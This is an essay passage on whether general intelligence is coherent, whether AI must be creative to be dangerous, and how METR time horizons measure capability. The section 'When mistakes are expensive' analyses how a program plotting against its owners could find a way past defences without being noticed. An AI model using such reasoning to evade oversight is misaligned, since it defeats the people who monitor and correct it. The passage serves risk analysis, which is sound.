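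Aaronson replied that Pinker had changed his claim. He argued that if we would recognize a thing on seeing it, the idea of it is coherent even if nobody can build it, as with a perpetual motion machine. He then imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably ask why one device should do such different things, but would be wrong to think that no device could do them all.

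Aaronson's example of the computer is a good answer to Pinker's comparison with Superman, because it shows that one mechanism can produce abilities with nothing obvious in common. But Turing explained in 1936 how a single machine could carry out any procedure that someone can write as a program, and Aaronson has no comparable explanation of general intelligence, so Pinker can still ask for one.

By the end, Pinker and Aaronson disagreed mostly about what people are likely to build. Pinker recalled the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which are physically possible but too difficult and not useful enough to be worth making. He saw no economic reason to duplicate a whole human being. Aaronson thought this was largely a matter of timescale. He had argued in June that separate AIs, each better than the best people at one task, would be enough to transform our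 lives. That argument depends only on comparisons on individual tasks, so it would hold even if Pinker were right about general intelligence.

### Pinker's claims since 2022

Some of Pinker's claims could be tested. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He thought this was because the program could not take in or express intentions. People now use later models for both jobs, with mixed results, as Norman found with his emails. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

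Pinker also doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders that Davis and Gary Marcus had found in GPT-3. Later models avoid many of them, and Chen and his co-authors could cite gold-medal performance at olympiads. But developers also changed how they trained the models, so these improvements don't show what size alone can do. Pinker's comparison with children has held up better. He estimated that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. Language models still need far more words than a child hears.

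In July 2022 Pinker thought AI was years, if not decades, away from surpassing human drivers, while Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already close. Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities, and reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have there. These are Waymo's own figures, for areas it has mapped in detail, but "decades" now looks too pessimistic. Pinker was right that success would come from engineering aimed specifically at driving.

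Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets has held up worst, since one chatbot can now translate a letter, write a program and summarize a contract. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who commented on the June exchange, had already noticed that the same models were good at both code and prose, and thought a single system might be useful in many professions. Pinker's remark that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures is untested because no such collection exists. No event could refute his claim that the concept of general intelligence is meaningless.

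### One number for every agent

Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined what general intelligence would consist of. Legg and Hutter had in fact proposed a formula in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A person pressing buttons counts as an agent.
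- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It determines how likely each observation and reward is after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward we should expect the agent to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
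- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one is right half the time, while an agent that always guesses two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

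There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally. They gave simpler ones more weight, following the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

By Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would rank above it. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that we may not do very well compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory information.

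They count it as an advantage that the measure puts all agents on a single scale. But the order can depend on the weights. In this invented case, two systems each face three environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total if K is 1, 2, 3 | Total if K is 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5125 | 0.5875 |

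If the complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A's total is then 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, slightly ahead of B's. Reversing the complexities puts B far ahead, although neither system has changed.

The complexities depend on the reference machine. For example, a programming language with a built-in command for chess makes chess very simple to describe. Switching to another machine can add no more bits than the length of a program that translates between the two. This is harmless for many purposes, but here a difference of even two bits multiplies or divides a weight by four, which is enough to reverse the order in the table.

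Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one construction, they gave nearly all the weight to an environment where the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it close to the top. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They admit that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify a natural one.

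Even with a sensible machine, the weighting has odd effects. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, though almost all environments are more complex. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of measures that allows any nonnegative weights and includes Legg and Hutter's measure.

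If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it would never rank below the other, whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can have this advantage across all the environments a computer could simulate, because if two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. But an agent can easily have this advantage on a limited list of tasks. In the example, A would have beaten B under any weights if it had scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. This makes Pinker's point more precise. No choice of weights is correct for intelligence in general, but a law firm knows which tasks it cares about and can rank a program against its staff on those.

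### Squirrels, strawberries and a scrambled optic nerve

Kelly thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence isn't a single dimension like loudness. If it were, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but no scientific measurement does this. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse than us at other things. Kelly likewise expects many AIs to be better than us at something, but none to be better at everything.

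The animal examples show that some minds are hard to rank, but a machine that did everything at least as well as people would be easy to rank against them. Kelly argues that no one will build such a machine, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialized ones. But those trade-offs apply when resources are fixed, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power as the human brain, which uses about 20 watts. A machine with that much power might do each task worse than a machine specialized for it and still do all of them better than a person.

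In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument against a single scale. They reject the usual picture in which AI climbs from narrow ability to the human level and then to superintelligence. An overall score requires someone to list the kinds of task, decide how much each matters and combine the results, and equally plausible ways of doing this would give the same system very different scores. They also don't see why people should set the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human tasks such as spelling.

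Some writers call human-like minds "familiar" and other minds "strange", and treat the difference as a matter of degree. They expect AI to stay strange, combining superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. An image-recognition program may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which would seem to put it far below us if intelligence were a single quantity. But nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities we would expect in a person with that score.

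Chilson and Schwitzgebel's advice about single successes and failures is sound, but their argument about scoring depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Two methods that give different numbers may still rank systems in the same order, and they usually will if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. They report weak correlations in animals, but we have to check AI models separately.

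The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, also starts from the limits of human minds but reaches a more alarming conclusion, that a truly general AI would already be superintelligent. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this definition, he argues, because machines can learn things we can't, such as telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. He says we overlook such tasks because our intelligence tests contain only things people can do.

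One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and LeCun imagines a device that shuffles their connections to the brain. He is sure that someone whose nerve was shuffled, even in infancy, would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Many image-recognition programs share this weakness, since they also rely on neighbouring points belonging together and would do badly on shuffled pictures.

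Yampolskiy's definition is so demanding that perhaps nothing could meet it, and defining general AI as superintelligent doesn't tell us whether anyone will build it. He also suggests that the AI systems of 2020, combined into one, would have outperformed any single person on average across all possible problems. That depends on how we count problems, which is also the difficulty with Legg and Hutter's weights. He argues more convincingly that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because it only needs to surpass people in a few strategic areas.

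### A general factor in AI models

Comparisons of AI models show much the same pattern that Spearman found in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and there was a strong general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks.

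In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three co-authors studied 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained the results better than one. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

The research organization Epoch AI uses the common pattern to rank models even when they haven't all taken the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. Because only the differences between C and D matter, it sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On this scale, Epoch's *AI capabilities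 progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, about 126, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The scale has no natural zero, so we can't use these scores to say how many times more capable one model is than another.

These results count against the idea that AI would develop as a collection of unrelated gadgets. You can predict a language model's score on one benchmark fairly well from its scores on several others, so a single ranking of language models is much less arbitrary than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument suggests.

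Correlated scores don't show that the models share one underlying ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and shoe size rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models tend to be larger and better trained than older ones, which would raise most of their scores together. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to score higher on the general factor. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge and skill.

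The general factor in models also isn't direct evidence about people, because it is calculated from differences among models. It need not have the same causes as human g or involve the same mix of abilities. To put people on Epoch's scale, someone would have to give them the same benchmarks and check that one number for each person predicted their scores reasonably well.

Human and machine intelligence may not fit on one scale. Suppose a benchmark of graduate chemistry questions has a difficulty of 130 and a benchmark of visual puzzles has a difficulty of 150, both with a steepness of 0.1. A woman who has never studied chemistry gets 20% on the first and 95% on the second. Her chemistry score would put her capability at about 116, well below GPT-4, while her puzzle score would put it at about 179, above GPT-6 Astra. The average of the two would be a poor guide to how she would do on either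 test.

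## Must AI be creative as people are to be dangerous?

Even if people and machines don't fit on one scale, a single human ability could still matter more than the others. Some critics think creativity is that ability. They say a machine could beat us at every task we know how to set and still never have an idea of its own. If they are right, people will always be able to outwit such a machine.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

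The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the best case for this view. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that scientists notice a problem, guess at an explanation, and then criticize and test the guess, rather than extracting theories from data. Astronomers couldn't read off from their measurements that the stars are distant suns, because someone had to think of it first.

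In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, Deutsch argued that nobody can program this ability in the usual way. Someone writing a program to convert temperatures can say in advance what the right output is for each input. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong post about the essay, quotes his contrasting example of a program that explains dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the movements of galaxies. If a programmer listed the acceptable explanations in advance and the program produced one of them, it wouldn't be new, because the programmer would already have thought of it. Deutsch still thinks AGI is possible, since the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks we first need a theory of how people create explanations, and nobody has one.

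The dark matter argument is less persuasive against a machine that learns, because a programmer who can write a test for good answers doesn't have to list them. For example, the rules of chess define checkmate without listing the games that end in it. But Deutsch can reply that nobody has such a test for explanations, which is an important difference.

He also thinks the ability is all or nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that anyone who can create explanations at all could create any explanation, given enough time and memory. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, applies this to machines and argues that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, that a real AGI would be a person, and that shackling its thinking would be slavery.

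*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Deutsch's idea to dismiss the usual fears about AI. It argues that language models remix what already exists, while people invent explanations that no past data contained. On this view, a machine that can't create explanations is only a tool, and one that can is a person, with no kind of thought that we lack. A machine of the second kind is not very reassuring, because people can be dangerous, and Deutsch allows that it might have far more speed and memory than we do. Any reassurance must therefore come from the claim that a machine without human creativity is too limited to be a threat.

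On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about the 21–24% of American adults who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey. He asked in what sense people who may be unable to find the expiry date on a driver's licence could invent quantum computing. A defender of universality can blame upbringing and lack of interest, but then universality is little help in predicting what anyone will do in the next ten years, which someone assessing a danger needs to know.

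Deutsch doubts that we can test for AGI as we test software. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks we recognize people as general intelligences by their stories, above all by how they chose what to care about. When Sam Altman of OpenAI asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how and why it had done so, Deutsch said that would convince him. That concession is surprising because a language model can write a plausible but false story about how it solved a problem.

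### Lovelace's objection

In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, Ada Lovelace objected that the machine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection depended on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer.

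Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own creative mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him. Lovelace's description also fits modern systems badly. Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but they don't know how to write out the instructions the trained model follows when it translates a poem. Deutsch can accept all this, because he denies only that the surprises are new explanations.

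### Boden's three kinds

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made such claims easier to test. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. She also described three ways of getting them:

- **Combining** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system.
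- **Exploring** finds new things within existing rules, such as an opening that no chess player has tried.
- **Transforming** changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

If machines only remix, they should produce nothing new in a field that experts have explored for decades. They could produce new results there and still never transform anything, but then experts should find that none of those results required giving up a rule everyone had taken for granted. Deutsch's dividing line doesn't match either boundary exactly, since a scientist can explain something new without changing any rules.

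Boden also distinguished whether computers can produce ideas that seem creative from whether they are really creative. She answered yes to the first question and regarded the second as philosophical. Only the first matters to someone worried about what a machine might do.

Claims that an AI has produced something new need careful checking. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, then deleted the claim after other researchers objected. GPT-5 had found published solutions that were missing from the website listing the problems. This was useful, but the solutions were not historically new.

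### Ten unrelated nouns

Researchers now give machines the tests psychologists use to measure creativity. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues published the largest comparison in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, using results from 100,000 people. The main test asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer estimates how far apart each pair of words is in meaning, based on how people use them in large collections of text, and the score is the average distance. "Cat" and "thimble" would score higher than "cat" and "dog."

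GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead. The models also repeated words across lists. One version of GPT-4 put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in fewer than 2% of theirs.

These models are now old, so the ranking may have changed. The test also measures only a simple kind of novelty, close to Boden's combining. It doesn't measure value, since a list of unrelated nouns isn't useful, and it can't show whether a model found the words as a person would. The repetition may be more relevant to danger than the average score, because a thousand copies of a model that all produce the same idea won't explore many more possibilities than one copy.

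Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford show that an idea's novelty can be a poor guide to its value. In 2024, expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, without knowing which were which. The team then had 43 researchers carry out randomly selected ideas. Once reviewers could see the results, the scores of the model's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas.

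### Finding things without insight

The argument against Deutsch's reassurance doesn't require a machine to pass any creativity test. It goes like this:

1. A system can do serious harm if it finds actions that work and that people didn't foresee well enough to prevent.
2. A process that tries many possibilities and keeps what works can find such actions without any insight into why they work.
3. Therefore a system can do serious harm without being creative in the way people are.

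Biological evolution is the best evidence for the second premise. Mutations happen without regard to what an organism needs, and those that help it reproduce become more common. Many bacteria that resist penicillin make an enzyme that breaks the drug apart, although no bacterium understands the chemistry. In a 2016 experiment, researchers at Harvard Medical School and the Technion let bacteria spread across a giant dish through bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. In about ten days, strains evolved that could survive a thousand times the dose that killed their ancestors. Resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019, despite the efforts of chemists, who can create explanations as bacteria cannot.

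Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explained in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) how we can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. If a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, he can predict that they will get there without knowing which way she will turn at the next junction. Likewise, a doctor can predict that careless use of an antibiotic will lead to resistance without being able to name the next mutation. So it is unfair to demand that anyone who fears a capable machine first describe exactly what it would do. But Yudkowsky's confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants to reach the airport and can find the way. To predict that a machine will find a way past our defences, we need similar evidence about its aims and its record.

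Deutsch agrees that evolution creates knowledge without understanding, but he thinks such knowledge has limited reach. The bacterium's enzyme works on penicillin and similar drugs, while a chemist who understands the enzyme can design a drug to block it. Evolution also gets stuck if every path to a better design leads through forms that can't survive, whereas a scientist can keep working on a theory that doesn't work yet. So the dispute is about how far a search can get without explanations. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks* argues that human creativity must also be a form of search, which past experience makes more efficient. If so, a machine might extend its reach by searching better, without a sudden jump to personhood.

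### Sixty-eight problems and 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is a good test of machines' progress because a computer can check the answers. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language with software that verifies every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark, built with Lean, of problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős problems website, chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were still open.

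Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each of five models had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. One of Astra's solutions, which cost $218, disproved a conjecture by counterexample. With more attempts and bigger budgets, Astra solved five problems in total, for over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but 172 attempts at other problems failed. Blind luck would have scattered the successes more widely, so it looks as if most of the problems were beyond the model's reach.

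Here the evidence of novelty is strong, because no solution existed for any model to copy. The evidence of value is fairly strong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a person. The results don't show whether the model worked as a mathematician does. The low score may understate the model's ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

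By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October released 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

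Mathematicians have checked only some of this work. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, marks which results have Lean proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* The independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

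There are also doubts about originality. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof can be new even if it relies on other people's ideas, as most human proofs do, but this looks more like combining and exploring than transforming.

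OpenAI announced more results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain problems must be. The company says it has formalized the disproof in Lean. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), the experts who will lead the checking include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI also claimed to have proved part of another famous problem, on Yang-Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it.

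Even a verified proof may explain very little. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team studied OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Mathematicians also complain that they can hardly follow many of the labs' papers. Deutsch could fairly say that the labs have mostly given mathematicians answers rather than the explanations they wanted.

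Answers alone can do damage. A fast method for factoring large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, even if no mathematician could say why the method worked.

### Who found the enzyme?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system in viruses that attack bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the search. Biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes from a huge database and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and reported it to the scientists, who tested it in the laboratory.

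Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same thing. He had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model. Mestre said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the company's scientists had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that mathematicians had raised similar questions about the Navier-Stokes proof two weeks earlier.

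So the finding may not be new in history, and nobody can yet say how valuable it is, because Anthropic's researchers don't know what the system does. They also haven't published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. The case is better evidence of how the agents worked. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London pointed out that they had to judge for themselves what was interesting, which is more than analysing a dataset on request. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought AI was good at finding needles in haystacks but not at "the imaginative breakthrough". Patient searching without imagination could still be dangerous, for example if the agents were looking for weak points in a country's water supply.

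### Research without an answer key

In the mathematics case, software could check each proof, and in the enzyme case, the agents had a clear kind of object to look for and biologists to test what they found. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such help. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

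The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. Both papers still failed badly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Reviewers found quality a bigger problem than originality, giving the papers 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality and 3 and 2 for originality. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, dropped them too soon and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

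The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own approaches to the questions. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways, although stronger models have appeared since. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on an idea. Deutsch considers criticizing a guess part of creating an explanation, so he might see little difference between lacking judgment and lacking creativity. But the distinction matters for risk, because developers could improve an agent's judgment without giving it the kind of creativity he has in mind.

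### When mistakes are expensive

Good judgment matters more outside mathematics because failed attempts have consequences. Suppose one idea in 10,000 would get a program past some defence. If it can test its ideas privately and without risk, 50,000 attempts give it a better than 99% chance of success. If it instead has to try each idea in the world, and each failure carries a 1% risk that someone notices and stops it for good, its chance of ever succeeding drops to about 1%. A program with better judgment, whose ideas work one time in ten, would succeed about 92% of the time under the same conditions.

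This limits how much we can learn about machines from evolution. Bacteria can survive as a population when nearly all their attempts fail, because there are so many of them and nobody can switch them off. If a program plotted against its owners by trial and error, they would usually notice long before it found something that worked. To succeed at a long plan against people who are watching, it would need some way to tell good ideas from bad ones before trying them. That needn't involve Deutsch's universal explanations, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked this ability.

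In some dangerous searches, trying another option takes little effort. An attacker can copy a piece of software, try to break into the copy as often as he likes, and see whether each attempt works. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-design program to favour toxic molecules. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. Those ratings were only predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules. Turning such a list into a weapon would still take chemists, equipment and time.

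People can also supply the judgment that a machine lacks. Anthropic's agents produced the shortlist, and its biologists evaluated it. A government that wanted new weapons could divide the work the same way, with its own scientists judging which of the machine's suggestions were worth pursuing.

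## What do tests that compare AI with people measure?

Developers often describe what a machine can do on its own by comparing it with people, but tests differ in how they make the comparison. METR expresses a model's result as an amount of human working time, in minutes or hours. In ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles created by the AI researcher François Chollet, human ability determines which puzzles belong in the test.

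### Measuring difficulty in working hours

A manager who knows that a model scored 70% on a set of programming problems still knows little about whether it could do an afternoon's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, proposed a scale that would be easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

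METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. One very slow time raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. If one programmer takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), while the ordinary average is 75.

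A model then attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, so each doubling of a task's length counts as an equal step:

p = 1/(1 + e^(b × d))

Here p is the chance of success, b is the steepness of the curve, and d is the number of doublings from the model's 50% horizon to the task's length. For tasks shorter than the horizon, d is negative.

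Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.6. A task that takes people 240 minutes is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The formula gives 80% when e^(b × d) is 1/4, which makes d about −2.3. Halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
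|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 35% |
| 240 minutes | 23% |

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But someone who needs a program to be right nearly every time can't learn much from a 50% horizon of one hour.

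GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how hard the work is, though people also mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The hours are those a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, would need, and someone who already knows the project may need much less time.

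### Timing a week of work

The 2025 paper gave leading models such as o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

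According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

Few such long tasks have measured human times. Timing a week-long task means paying a specialist for a week, and a failed attempt gives no completion time. When METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times its testers took when checking that the task worked.

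*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much this uncertainty matters. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, so a task that most people failed can look quicker than it is. Accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

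The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. But METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with easier ones. That could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for it.

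The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

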